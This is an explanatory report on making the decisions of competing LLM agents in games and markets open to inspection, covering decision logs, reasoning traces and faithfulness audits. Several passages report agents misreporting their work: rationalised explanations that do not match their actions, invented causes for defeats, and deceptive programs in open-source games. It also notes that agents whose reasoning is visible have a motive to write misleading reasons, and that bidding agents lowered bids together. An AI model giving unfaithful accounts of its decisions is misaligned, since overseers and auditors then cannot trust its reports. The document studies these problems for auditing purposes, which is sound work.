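# Making the decisions of competing, adaptive LLM agents open to inspection

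## What competing LLM agents do, and who needs their decisions explained

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network trained to continue text. An LLM agent is such a model placed in a program that feeds it observations and carries out the actions it chooses. Researchers and companies now have these agents compete at chess and poker, in pricing games, in simulated businesses and on live markets. The agents usually write out reasons in plain language before they act, so their decisions look much easier to inspect than those of earlier game-playing programs. It is harder to establish whether the written reasons are the ones that led to the decisions, and the answer can matter a lot to anyone who has to rank the agents, regulate them or trade against them.

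### How an agent takes a turn

*Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual cycle on a platform that Google DeepMind and the competition site Kaggle built for matches between models. In chess, the program around the model (the harness) writes the current position and all the moves so far into a prompt, the text the model receives. The prompt asks the model to reason step by step and then give the strongest legal move. The model writes a reasoning trace (the text leading up to a decision, which many papers call a chain of thought) and ends with a move in a fixed format. The harness checks the move and plays it, the opponent replies, and the new position becomes the next observation. After an illegal move, the model is told only that the move was illegal, and four failures in a row lose the game.

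In games with simultaneous moves, the harness must withhold each agent's answer from the others until all have answered. In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026) ran each agent in an isolated session and collected every action before computing the results and sending them out as feedback.

The prompt also affects the reasons an agent gives. Game Arena's poker prompt instructs the model to maximise its expected winnings and to justify each action in poker terms, such as pot odds (the cost of staying in a hand compared with the size of the pot). In pilot runs without the instruction to justify actions, models often gave no strategic justification.

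*A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* (Gao, Geng and colleagues, 2025) writes an agent's policy as $\pi_\theta(a \mid o)$, the probability of each action $a$ given an observation $o$. Here $\theta = (\psi, C)$ combines the model $\psi$ with its context $C$, meaning the prompt and any memory. The same model with a different context is therefore a different decision-maker. *AI Agent Behavioral Science* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2025) argues that behaviour comes from the model together with its memory, tools and surroundings, so studying the model's internals alone cannot explain it.

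### Four ways to adapt

An adaptive agent changes its strategy during a competition. The simplest way to do this is through the context, without changing the model's weights. Game Arena splits its poker matches into episodes of 100 hands, and each prompt includes the full text of the episode's earlier hands, with both players' cards revealed. The model may play hand 90 differently from hand 5 because its prompt now includes 89 earlier hands. The next episode starts without that record.

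Stored notes last longer and can affect later games. In *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents*, Madmoun and Lahlou (2025) had a separate model write strategic lessons after each game in a series and added them to the start of the prompts for the next game. Agents with these lessons averaged 153.6 tokens in the final game, against 211.7 for agents that had played no earlier games. When the researchers kept the series but replaced the lessons with bland advice ("Consider your options carefully"), the average rose to 251.1, so it was the content of the lessons that lowered the average, not the series of games. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reserves the term "self-evolving" for agents that decide for themselves what to keep or change. That would exclude this set-up, but an auditor has to read the notes regardless of who wrote them.

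An agent can also rewrite code. In the *CodeClash* benchmark (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2025), models write programs that play a game for them. In each of a tournament's 15 rounds, a model has up to 30 turns to edit its program. The programs then compete, and the logs are copied back for the next edit. Readers can inspect the strategy line by line in the code, but the models' reasons for changing it are less dependable. Even the top models invented causes for their defeats and made changes without checking that they helped.

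Further training alters the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output. *Strat-Reasoner* (2026) trains a model on multiplayer games using reinforcement learning, which adjusts the weights towards behaviour that earned a reward. This training leaves no note or edited file that records what the agent learned.

### One round of the Prisoner's Dilemma

The Prisoner's Dilemma covers most of the game theory needed here. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* traces the game to an experiment in early 1950, in which Flood and Dresher persuaded two colleagues to play it a hundred times in a row. Players A and B each choose to cooperate or defect without first seeing the other's choice. The payoffs below (A's first) are used in current LLM studies such as *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (2026).

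| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

A best response is the action with the highest expected payoff, given a belief about what the opponent will do. Suppose A believes that B will cooperate with probability $q$. On average, A then earns $3q$ by cooperating and $5q + 1(1-q) = 1 + 4q$ by defecting. Defecting earns $1 + q$ more, so it is the best response whatever A believes. The same holds for B, so both defect and get 1 each, although each would have got 3 if both had cooperated. Mutual defection is a Nash equilibrium because neither player can gain by changing its choice alone.

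Over several rounds, a player's beliefs about its opponent start to matter. In ten rounds against an opponent that always defects, constant defection earns 10 and constant cooperation earns nothing. Against Tit-for-Tat, a rule that cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move, constant defection earns 14 and constant cooperation earns 30. The opponent's rule is hidden information, meaning a fact that bears on the decision but that the player cannot see. A reader who sees "cooperate" in round one of a log cannot tell whether the agent expected Tit-for-Tat, made a mistake, or tends to cooperate with anyone.

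*Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025) reports a mistake of this kind. In matches with a 75% chance of ending after each round, a Gemini model wrote that it expected four rounds, when the correct figure is 1.33. The error changes which strategy does better against Tit-for-Tat. With the payoffs above, constant cooperation would earn 12 points and constant defection 8 if matches averaged four rounds. At 1.33 rounds, cooperation earns 4 and defection 5.33. The model argued for cooperation. The paper takes this as a sign that the written reasoning helped shape the choice, which is a fair reading, though a model already disposed to cooperate could have produced the same calculation.

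### The main kinds of competition

Games like this one, whose payoffs fit in a table, are called matrix games. They are convenient for an auditor because anyone can compute the best response to a stated belief.

Poker adds hidden cards and a lot of luck. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues had ten models play 900,000 hands and dealt every sequence of cards twice, with the seats swapped, to reduce the effect of luck. Success did not carry over from one game to another. Gemini 3 Pro Preview ranked first in chess and in Werewolf, a party game of secret roles and persuasion, but lost money at poker. These were the models of February 2026, so the rankings are out of date. *MINDGAMES* (2026) is similar but uses agents that outside entrants submitted, and it includes turn-by-turn records of 29,571 games.

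Pricing and bidding games are closer to business. Yao and colleagues ran one in which agents bid for shares of a fixed resource. Agents told to maximise their profit for the current round drifted to the Nash equilibrium. When two agents were given a ten-round horizon and a hint that everyone would save money if they all bid less, they lowered their bids together and ended near the best joint outcome. In simulated businesses, agents make such choices over a long period while ordering stock, setting prices and dealing with competitors. In Vending-Bench Arena, for example, they operate rival vending machines. In live markets, as in the Alpha Arena trading contest, agents handle real money, and nobody can compute the correct action in advance or replay the same week.

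### Transparency, interpretability and faithfulness

People use "explainable" for several properties that can come apart. NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), part of a framework that the US standards institute is now revising, ties transparency to the question of what happened in a system and interpretability to the question of why. For a competition, transparency means that the records are available: prompts, traces, actions, results. Interpretability means that someone can work out from them why the agent acted as it did. (Machine-learning researchers also use the word for the study of a model's internal activity.)

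*From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) defines faithfulness as the extent to which an explanation accurately reflects the model's decision process, and contrasts it with plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation seems. An arena that publishes every trace is fully transparent, but the traces can still mislead. Similarly, a CodeClash program can be fully interpretable even if the model's account of why it wrote the program is false. A faithful explanation can also contain mistaken reasoning. If the Gemini model did cooperate because it expected four rounds, its explanation was faithful even though its arithmetic was wrong.

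There are reasons to doubt self-explanations, the accounts that agents give of their own behaviour. Herrewijnen and colleagues argue that a model has no access to the process that generates its output, and that asking it for reasons can change its decision. *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026) compared traces with internal activity in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and found the traces incomplete, because the model sometimes relied on concepts that it never put into words. Partial accounts can still be useful, however. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) proposes a workable standard, that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do on related inputs. For example, if an agent says that it copies its rival's last move, an observer can check whether it defects after its rival does.

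### Who asks, and what they need

| Who asks | Their question | What would help to answer it |
|---|---|---|
| Organisers | Did this agent win within the rules, and would it win again? | Complete records and repeated runs |
| Entrants | Why did our agent lose, and what should we change? | The costly decisions, with the reasons given at the time |
| Model developers | Does the behaviour come from the model or from the prompt, notes and tools around it? | Runs with one part exchanged, and the model's internal activity |
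| Regulators | Did an agent break a rule, for example by colluding on prices, and who answers for it? | An audit trail that an outsider can check |
| People affected by the outcome | What part did the agent play in what happened to me? | A short account in ordinary language that they can contest |
| Officials and researchers | Does this behaviour tell us anything about real markets, firms or states? | Faithful explanations, and evidence that the simulation reproduces the real thing |

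There is documented demand for records, at least inside companies. Elsayed and Jones (2026), in *Agentic Explainability at Scale*, surveyed 370 executives involved in AI governance, and 76.1% rated audit trails of an agent's logic and sources critical or highly critical. Both authors work for Credo AI, which sells governance software. The survey also concerned business agents in general, so it provides little evidence about tournaments. *Addressing Explainability of Generative AI using SMILE* (2026) also describes regulators as relying on audit trails, and suggests that insurers and advocacy groups would too.

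*Regulating AI Agents* (2026) explains that the EU's AI Act requires those who deploy certain high-risk systems to give people affected by a decision a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role in it. A July 2026 amendment postponed the Act's high-risk duties until December 2027 at the earliest. These duties would hardly apply to a poker tournament, but they might apply to an agent that performed well in a simulated market and was then used to assess people's creditworthiness.

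Researchers rely most heavily on what the agents write. *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) sorts the private reasoning of agents in simulated conflicts by its main logic. In the baseline game, 50.8% of the entries were mainly about cooperating when the end of the game was unknown, and 27.9% were mainly about precaution or striking first. These figures describe what the agents wrote. Treating the stated reasons as the causes of the agents' attacks assumes that the writing faithfully reflected how the agents decided, and applying the figures to real states requires a further argument about the simulation.

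### Why competition makes explaining harder

To explain a single prediction, such as a refused loan, an analyst can change one entry in the application, keep the rest fixed and see whether the answer changes. The applicant's income does not react to the test. In a competition, the most important input is usually another player, who can react, and the agent's decision depends on what it believes about that player. One of the bidding agents that Yao and colleagues studied kept its bid at 0.1 while its rival bid 0.2. The reason given in its trace was that the rival had not yet seen the low bid and would probably match it in the next round. The record of bids does not show that expectation.

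The other players also change, so an explanation can go out of date in the middle of a match. *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* found that once the model had settled on a view of the game, it rarely revisited that view, and poor decisions accumulated. An explanation of such a decision may report the agent's belief accurately even though the opponent no longer plays that way. Dealing the same cards again does not help much either. In Game Arena's mirrored poker matches, the deals were identical, but the situations diverged as the models acted differently and formed different views of each other.

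Who reads the explanation also matters, because it can reveal private information. *AI for Explaining Decisions in Multi-Agent Environments* (Kraus, Azaria and colleagues, 2019) raised this problem before LLM agents existed, using the example of a shared taxi that drops Alice off before Bob. An honest explanation to Bob may have to mention that Alice teaches at eight, which is private. Disclosure is a bigger problem between rivals, because a player who knows an opponent's reasons can exploit them, and an agent whose reasons are visible has a motive to write misleading ones.

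Disclosure can change which strategies make sense. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, study games in which players submit programs that their opponents can read. In the one-round Prisoner's Dilemma, for example, a program could cooperate with an exact copy of itself and defect against everything else. If both players submit this program, each earns 3, and a player who switches to any other program gets at most 1. Mutual cooperation is therefore an equilibrium, which it is not when choices are secret. In their experiments, LLM agents wrote various kinds of cooperative programs, as well as deceptive ones.

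Yang and colleagues tested a milder form of openness by giving three models a copy of the opponent's code from the previous round. GPT-5's share of rounds won rose by 7.8 percentage points and Gemini 2.5 Pro's fell by 5.5. GPT-5 opened the rival code in only 12.8% of rounds, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 opened it in 99.3% and did slightly worse than before. With ten tournaments per pairing, some of these changes may be due to chance, and it is unclear whether reading the code caused GPT-5's improvement.

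In Werewolf, Game Arena has each model return a public message or vote and, separately, private reasoning that only analysts see. This protects the game in progress, but the platform also releases its game records for research, and anyone preparing an agent for the next tournament can study them too.

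## Recording each decision with an explanation that can be checked

To explain a decision after a match, an organiser has to reconstruct the situation the agent was in. Besides a list of moves and the agent's comments on them, the organiser needs the model's full input and output at that moment, and an independent figure to compare the output with. A decision record is a log entry that holds all of this for one decision.

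### What goes into the record

*TriEx* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) records six things about each decision: the observation, the legal actions, the action taken, the agent's explanation, its profile of each opponent, and reference values that the game software computes, such as the odds. An LLM agent can act differently on the same observation under different settings, so the record needs a few more entries.

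| Entry | What to store | Problem if it is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | The full text sent to the model, not just the template | Nobody knows which facts the agent had |
| Model | The exact version and the provider | A rerun may use a different model |
| Settings | Temperature (how much chance enters the choice of words), random seed, amount of reasoning | A change of settings looks like a change of strategy |
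| Notes and messages | Their contents at the moment of decision | New behaviour has no visible cause |
| Legal actions | The full list, with the meaning of each code | Nobody can tell what the agent turned down |
| Reasoning | The trace or a summary, labelled as one or the other | Readers mistake a summary for the original |
| Action | The model's literal answer and the action the game carried out | The harness's corrections look like the agent's choices |
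| Reference values | The figures and the method behind them | There is nothing to check the explanation against |

The poker experiments of Wang and colleagues show why the exact prompt and answer matter. The paper describes giving the agents an estimate of their chance of winning, but the prompt template in its appendix has no field with that name. An agent that has the estimate can copy it into its explanation, while one without it must judge its own cards. The game software also corrects illegal answers, so if a model answers "check" when there is a bet to meet, the software folds its hand. A log of final actions would then show a fold next to an explanation of why the agent wanted to stay in.

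An agent's settings can change in ways that are easy to miss. Providers let the caller choose how much a model reasons. Google Cloud, for example, offers levels from minimal to high. OpenAI lets the caller change the level mid-conversation, but the response still reports the original level, so the organiser has to log the change separately. Unlike earlier models, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models also reuse their hidden reasoning from earlier turns by default. The response shows whether this mode was in effect, and the record should include it because it determines whether the agent builds on its reasoning from earlier rounds or starts afresh.

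### Platforms that show reasoning during play

Some platforms already store and display much of this. *Game Reasoning Arena* (Cipolina-Kun, Nezhurina and Jitsev, 2025) logs the board, the agent's reasoning, the chosen move and the time for games from tic-tac-toe to chess. Its sample record comes from Connect Four, in which players drop pieces into columns and try to line up four. A Llama 3 8B agent plays column 3 and explains that it needs to block an opponent who has two pieces in column 2.

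A reader can check this against the stored board. The opponent has two pieces stacked in the third column from the left. If the software counts columns from zero, that is column 2, and a piece in column 3 does not block it. If the software counts from one, the move does block the opponent, but the agent has named the wrong column. The explanation doesn't fit the board either way, but the record does not give the numbering, so it is unclear which mistake the agent made.

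The platform also automatically sorts the reasoning into types such as "blocking" and "opponent modelling", and charts how the mix changes over a game. These labels describe the topic of the text, so the Connect Four explanation would count as "blocking" whether or not the move blocked anything.

*From Thought to Action* (Tsai, Hsieh and colleagues, 2026) presents a similar display for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, with actions, payoffs and extracts from the reasoning side by side. Users can change the payoffs, the noise and the chance of another round. In one ten-round demonstration, Gemini 2.5 Flash defected in the first round. Its stated reason was that both players would defect in the last round and therefore in every earlier one. In round 3, its reasoning included an estimate that cooperating would earn 31 against Tit-for-Tat and defecting 17, and it cooperated. Users could see from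 the display that the first argument had not settled the model's strategy. The demonstration does not test whether either argument produced the move shown beside it.

### Who can see what

How much of the record a person can obtain depends on their position.

| Position | Prompts and settings | Reasoning | Internal activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside observer | What the organiser publishes | What the organiser publishes | None |
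| Organiser using a commercial model | Everything the organiser sent | A summary at most, and encrypted data | None |
| Organiser running an open-weight model (one that anyone can download) | Everything | The full trace | Everything |
| Developer of a commercial model | Everything in its own tests | The full trace | Everything |

The main commercial providers no longer give customers the raw reasoning. According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, no setting returns it. Customers can request a summary written by a different model, and the newer Claude models return no readable reasoning unless they do. OpenAI also withholds the raw text and offers summaries on request. According to Google's *Gemini가 생각 중*, the Korean edition of its guide to Gemini's reasoning, each reasoning step comes with an encrypted signature and an optional summary, which may be empty. Google's *Gemini thinking* adds that only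 one of Google's two programming interfaces has separate reasoning steps, so the harness has to be written for the interface it uses.

AWS's *Differences in thinking across model versions* (2026) notes that Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned its full reasoning, while the Claude 4 models returned summaries. Findings about an older model's traces may therefore rest on text that nobody outside Anthropic can get from its successors. Organisers who need full traces can run an open-weight model. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* explains how to return the raw reasoning of the company's open-weight models. OpenAI's hosted models do not offer raw reasoning.

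An auditor cannot be sure that a summary accurately reflects the trace, or that the trace accurately reflects how the model decided. Asking the agent to write out its reasoning in the answer is not a reliable workaround, because several Claude models may refuse requests for their internal reasoning. Asking for a short justification of a move is a different request, but an organiser would be wise to test the wording before a tournament and log any refusals.

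The encryption also limits reruns. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* explains that customers receive Claude's reasoning as encrypted blocks and send them back with the next turn so that the model can continue from them. With Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's system returns an error if anything before a block has changed, unless the customer agrees to drop the block. This is meant to stop others from training rival models on Claude's reasoning, a practice called distillation. Only the account that created a block, or a linked account, can use it, so an outside auditor cannot rerun the match with the original reasoning, even with the organiser's complete logs. OpenAI similarly removes reasoning from GPT-6.2 conversations when someone edits the history before it.

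These rules complicate basic tests, such as whether an agent would have bid differently in round 8 if its rival had bid more in round 4. Editing round 4 also removes the agent's hidden reasoning from the rounds in between, so an auditor cannot tell which of the two changes affected the bid. An organiser can avoid this problem by sending each decision as a new request with the whole history in plain text. The agent then loses any earlier reasoning it didn't write in its notes, but an auditor can read those notes.

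### Why feature attribution is not enough

Even a complete record has to be turned into an explanation. For models that make single predictions, researchers often use feature attribution, which estimates how much each part of the input contributed to the output. The best-known method, SHAP, adds a feature to different combinations of the other features and averages the resulting changes in the output.

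In *From Features to Actions*, Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues (2026) first tried attribution on the kind of task it was made for, sorting job advertisements into IT and other work. They altered the inputs slightly and checked whether the words kept their order of importance, using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and around 0 for unrelated ones. The correlation was 0.86 for a simple classifier and 0.61 for a small neural network.

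The classifier computes one output from one input, $y = f(x)$, but an agent takes many steps. At step $t$ it takes an action $a_t$ in state $s_t$ and receives an observation $o_t$, which helps to determine the next state $s_{t+1}$, so each action affects the later inputs. For example, an agent might defect by mistake in round 6 against a Tit-for-Tat player, which retaliates in round 7, and the agent then defects again in round 8. Attribution for round 8 would probably point to the opponent's defection. That may well be right for round 8, but an entrant who wants to know why the agent lost needs to know about round 6.

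The alternative is to diagnose the whole run from its log. The researchers did this for an agent based on OpenAI's o4-mini, which used software tools to carry out 50 airline customer-service tasks. Another model, GPT-5, checked each log for six kinds of fault without being told the outcome. The fault most closely associated with failure was losing track of the state of the task, for example by relying on outdated information. It occurred in 53% of failed runs and 19% of successful ones. Runs with this fault succeeded 37.5% of the time, compared with 73.5% for runs without it. The paper's headline figure of a 49% reduction in success is the relative difference between these rates.

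These percentages are based on small numbers, since only 16 runs had the fault. They also correspond to 31 successes and 19 failures, whereas the paper's table of results lists 28 and 22. A fault in the log did not always do harm. Errors in using tools were more common in the successful runs (45%) than in the failed ones (32%). In a second set of 33 web tasks, the agent succeeded only twice, which is too few for a comparison.

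Chaduvula and colleagues combined the two approaches by turning the six faults into yes-or-no features, training a simple model to predict success from them and applying SHAP to that model. Failing to follow the user's intent ranked as the most influential fault, just ahead of losing track of the state. A developer can use a ranking like this to decide what to work on across many runs, but still has to read the log of an individual run to find out what went wrong in it. The researchers did not apply SHAP to the agents' raw prompts, so their case against it rests more on the argument about sequences than on a direct comparison. None of the tasks involved a rival, but the argument applies to any agent whose actions change what it sees next, including all competing agents.

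They recommend keeping each explanation together with the evidence for it and the result of a check of its reliability. A good decision record supplies the explanation and the evidence. Checking reliability is harder, and the poker experiments are a detailed attempt to do it.

### An explanation, a profile and an audit in poker

In Texas Hold'em, each player receives two private cards, and a round of betting follows. The dealer then reveals three shared cards, then a fourth, then a fifth, with more betting after each step. Wang and colleagues put six LLM agents at tables with five rule-based players and ran 50 matches of 30 hands each. The models, including GPT-4.1-mini and Llama 4 Maverick, date from 2025 and are much weaker than current ones. The rule-based players had fixed styles; one, for example, called often and rarely raised.

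Before each action, the agent writes one or two sentences of explanation and fills in a short form. It has to rate its hand as weak, medium or strong, describe its attitude to risk, choose a goal (such as limiting losses or bluffing) and name at most one opponent profile that influenced it. It then gives its action, which the software carries out. Because the agent records its reasons before it sees the result, it can't adjust them to fit. It may still have chosen the action before writing the explanation, particularly if the model reasons in hidden text first.

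The agent updates its opponent profiles in a separate step after each hand. It reads a statistical summary of an opponent's play and rates the opponent from 0 to 1 on five traits: risk tolerance, aggressiveness, bluffing frequency, tendency to call, and tendency to stay in until the cards are shown. It adds a sentence on the opponent's style and another on the reason for the update. The software moves each rating by at most 0.05 per hand, so the profile is partly determined by the software.

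The fixed players make it possible to check the profiles. The models soon ranked these players in roughly the right order for aggressiveness, which shows directly in the betting, but their rankings for risk tolerance differed. The paper also compares each trait with statistics of actual play and reports many correlations of 0.8 or more. These correlations are weaker evidence than they appear, because they rest on five players and the researchers chose the best-fitting statistic for each model and trait.

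The audit uses reference values from the game. Suppose the pot holds 300 chips and it costs 100 to call. If the agent wins with probability $p$, calling earns on average $300p - 100(1-p) = 400p - 100$, which is positive when $p$ is above 25%. The software estimates $p$ by dealing the unknown cards at random many times. A rule-based checker looks for missing statements and for contradictions with such figures. An LLM auditor also reads the whole record, scores the explanation from 1 to 5, and judges whether it is a rationalisation, meaning a justification made up to fit the action. Under the auditor's instructions, an agent that calls itself conservative while raising by three-quarters of the pot can get at most 2 for consistency about risk. The six models that played also served as auditors.

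### What the audit measures

The results cover 2,427 decisions.

| Stage of the hand | Decisions | Rationalised, according to the checker | Rationalised, according to the LLM auditor | Auditor's average score (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the shared cards | 1,533 | 15% | 31% | 3.92 |
| Three shared cards | 411 | 27% | 61% | 3.03 |
| Four shared cards | 291 | 33% | 64% | 2.88 |
| Five shared cards | 192 | 39% | 65% | 2.86 |

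Most explanations were rated faithful before the shared cards appeared, and most were rated rationalised afterwards. The paper concludes that faithfulness declines as decisions become more complex. This may be true, but neither audit observes how the model reached its decision. The checker measures whether the agent's statements and actions agree with poker arithmetic. If an agent raises because it overrates its hand, it can fail this check even though "strong hand" is a faithful explanation. An agent with a fixed habit of calling could pass every check by writing a correct account of the odds. The arithmetic gets harder as more shared cards appear, so the ratings could fall even if the explanations stayed equally faithful.

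The reference values also have a weakness, because dealing the opponents' cards at random ignores what their betting reveals. When a cautious player suddenly raises, a sensible agent lowers its estimate of its own chances and may fold a decent hand. That fold looks like a mistake when measured against random cards, even though it results from the kind of attention to opponents that the profiles are meant to record.

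The checker also marked all 278 high-risk actions as rationalised, compared with 11% of the others, so it can't separate good explanations of large bets from bad ones. High-risk actions rose from 9% of decisions before the shared cards to 17% with five shared cards, which accounts for some of the rise in the checker's column.

The LLM auditors agreed with one another more on categories and rankings than on exact scores. They were right 95% to almost 100% of the time when judging whether an agent had rated an opponent too high or too low. Their scores for how well the profiles matched actual play were much less reliable, with rank correlations between 0.12 and 0.72 depending on the auditor. Wang and colleagues reasonably advise trusting the categories over the scores. But judging whether a rating was too high or too low was easy, because the auditor's prompt contained both the agent's ratings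 and the actual statistics, and the auditor only had to compare them. The high accuracy does not extend to judging whether an explanation is faithful.

The audit can still save a lot of reading when used more modestly. An organiser with thousands of records could have people look first at the decisions where the explanation, the action and the reference values disagree. These decisions are also good candidates for further tests, and later for a report to people who don't play poker.

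### Does the profile affect the play?

The last experiment in the paper is an intervention, in which the researchers change one thing and see what follows. They took a logged decision, altered one trait in the opponent profiles and asked the model to decide again. The new rating was

$$p' = \sigma(\operatorname{logit}(p) \pm 2.5)$$

where $\operatorname{logit}(p) = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$ and $\sigma$ is the inverse function, which keeps the result between 0 and 1. A rating of 0.5 becomes 0.92 or 0.08, so the change is large. It altered 26% of actions for aggressiveness and 27% for risk tolerance. The paper reports that 89% and 88% respectively were consistent with the expected direction.

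Wang and colleagues take this as evidence that agents hold beliefs about their opponents and act on them. But the experiment shows at most that the agent responds to the text of the profile, because the prompt contains both the profile and an instruction to use it. The model might have a different estimate of the opponent that it never writes down. Finding out would require a probe, a classifier that detects such estimates in the model's internal activity.

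Even the models' response to the text is uncertain, because they often chose a different action when nothing had been altered. For aggressiveness, the researchers repeated the decisions with the profiles unchanged, and an average of 24.6% of actions across the six models differed from the logged ones. With the altered profiles, the average was 25.3%, only 0.7 percentage points higher.

The paper answers that random changes have no preferred direction, whereas the changes after an intervention follow the direction of the altered trait. Its own figures often don't show this. DeepSeek-V3.2 folded 5.0 percentage points less often when the researchers increased the aggressiveness ratings in its profiles, and 4.8 points less often when they reduced them. Qwen3-32B raised about 4 points more often in both cases.

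These shifts are hard to reconcile with 88 to 89% consistency, and the paper gives no formula for that figure. The researchers may have counted unchanged actions as consistent. If so, a model that changed 26% of its actions at random, half of them in each direction, would score 74 + 13 = 87%. The results for individual models fit this explanation quite well. On risk tolerance, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite changed 13 to 15% of its actions and scored 93 to 94%, while Llama 4 Maverick changed 40% and scored 78 to 82%. This fit does not prove that the figure was calculated this way, but without the formula, the consistency figure is weak evidence that the profiles guided the play.

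The experiment would be more convincing if it ran each decision many times with the original profile and with each altered one, then compared how often the agent folds, calls and raises. If the profile matters, increasing and decreasing a trait should move those frequencies in opposite directions, by more than they vary between batches of identical reruns.

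## Testing an agent's explanation against its reasoning and its action

*Grounding Natural Language for Multi-agent Decision-Making with Multi-agentic LLMs* (Huh and Mohapatra, 2025) argues for agents that reason and communicate in ordinary language. Agents in older systems exchanged either fixed symbols or signals learned in training, and people often could not interpret the learned signals. If agents reason and negotiate in English, a person can read what one agent expects of another and what it intends to do.

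The design divides each turn of games such as the Prisoner's Dilemma into stages. An agent first writes out possible scenarios and its own aims. It may then exchange messages with the other players before reasoning step by step towards an action. After the result, it describes what other choices would have led to, and in repeated games it also writes a short summary for later rounds. An auditor therefore has text from before, during and after the decision.

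An auditor can test part of the link between this text and the action without access to the model's internals, by checking whether the agent's announced decision follows from its reasoning and whether the agent then carries out that decision.

### Comparing the stated decision with the action

The TriEx audit compared agents' explanations with poker arithmetic. *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (Wang, 2026), a separate poker study, compares the parts of an agent's answer with one another. Four copies of one model played at the same table, each with a different prompt: a bare instruction to play well, a request for step-by-step reasoning, an assigned playing style, or a decision rule. Wang ran 200 hands with each of three models and reset every stack to 10,000 chips before each hand.

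The agents that reasoned step by step had to state their conclusion on a separate line beginning with "DECISION". Below it they wrote the action in a machine-readable format for the game software. Wang compared the action with this line and with the output of a simple program that searched the free text for phrases such as "should raise" and took the last one as the agent's conclusion.

| Model | Mismatch using the phrase search | Answers the search could read | Mismatch using the DECISION line | Answers with a readable line |
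|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 26.4% | 51% | 0.7% | 95% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 22.0% | 76% | 1.8% | 100% |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | too few to measure | 0.7% | 1.4% | 62% |

The search program created most of the apparent contradictions. When an agent weighs several actions, its reasoning mentions all of them, and the last one mentioned is often one that the agent rejected. DeepSeek-Reasoner returns its reasoning separately from its answer, so the program had almost no text to search.

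The comparison is more convincing for Flash-Lite than for Haiku. Flash-Lite's error margins are consistent with both methods being applied to the same 441 decisions. Haiku's are consistent with about 200 decisions for the phrase search and more than 1,900 for the DECISION line, which probably came from a later run with a different prompt. Even so, the difference is large enough to cast doubt on mismatch rates found by searching free text. Organisers can easily avoid the problem by asking for the decision on its own line.

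The close agreement between line and action is also weaker evidence than it may seem, because one follows the other at the end of the same answer and the model mostly has to repeat a word. A model that chose "call" before writing anything, and then wrote a justification, would get a perfect score. The low mismatch rates show that agents do what they announce, but not that the reasoning caused either the announcement or the action.

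### When the decision breaks the stated rule

To check the step from reasoning to decision, Wang needed reasoning that a program could read. In a further run, agents wrote four labelled lines before acting: their equity (their expected share of the pot, roughly their chance of winning), the pot odds, the rule and the decision. The prompts defined pot odds as

$$\text{pot odds} = \frac{\text{cost to call}}{\text{pot} + \text{cost to call}}$$

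The rule was to fold if equity is below the pot odds, raise if it exceeds them by more than 0.05, and otherwise call.

In one logged hand, Haiku put its equity at 0.42 and the pot odds at 0.167, which would be correct for a call of 10 chips into a pot of 50. The threshold for raising was therefore 0.167 + 0.05 = 0.217. Haiku's equity estimate was almost twice that, so the rule required a raise. Haiku wrote out the rule correctly but then announced a call, saying its hand had only "marginal strength" against several opponents. On these figures, calling would still earn 0.42 × 50 − 0.58 × 10 = 15.2 chips on average, ignoring later bets, while folding would earn nothing.

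Haiku gave 1,928 usable answers over 150 hands, and 62.1% matched the reference action. The software computed that action by applying a similar rule to a simulated equity. Wang classified the errors and repeated the exercise with DeepSeek-Reasoner.

| Cause of the error | Haiku 4.5 (653 errors) | DeepSeek-Reasoner (466 errors) |
|---|---|---|
| Equity estimate wrong by more than 0.15 | 37.8% | 51.5% |
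| Decision broke the stated rule | 33.4% | 8.4% |
| Borderline case | 28.8% | 40.1% |

Haiku broke the stated rule in 218 of these cases. In all but one (99.5%), it was too cautious, calling, checking or folding when the rule required a raise. Its stated equity was well above the threshold, by 0.19 on average. Wang argues that arithmetic errors would go in both directions, so a tendency to hedge must be overriding the rule.

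The rule may account for some of this pattern. When nobody has bet, calling costs nothing, so the pot odds are zero and the rule requires a raise with any equity above 0.05, while the average equity at a table of four is 0.25. Good players often check in that position, and the rule would count every such check as a cautious error. Random errors would be evenly balanced only if the rule allowed as many chances to be too bold as to be too cautious.

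The prompt also supplied the rule word for word for the agent to copy, so the rule was not really the agent's own. Pot odds show whether calling is better than folding, but whether raising is better than calling depends on how the opponents will respond, which the rule ignores. An agent that copies the rule and then calls, explaining that its hand is weak against several opponents, may disagree with the rule for a sensible reason.

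Wang correctly points out that the check does not depend on the rule being good poker, since Haiku's four lines contradict one another whether or not the rule is good. But the explanation may still be faithful if the remark about marginal strength accurately describes what tipped the decision.

### Telling the agent to follow the rule

Wang then told two of the four agents at a Haiku table to apply the rule mechanically, without caveats about the quality of their hands. Over 150 hands, these two broke the rule in 6.8% of decisions, compared with 13.9% for the agents with the ordinary prompt. Their agreement with the reference action was also higher, at 68.8% compared with 60.6%. Haiku can evidently compare the two numbers when told to. Of the remaining violations, 96.4% were still too cautious.

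The instruction made explanations and actions match more closely by changing the actions. That makes the log easier to check, but it doesn't mean the agents played better, and with a rule this aggressive they may have played worse.

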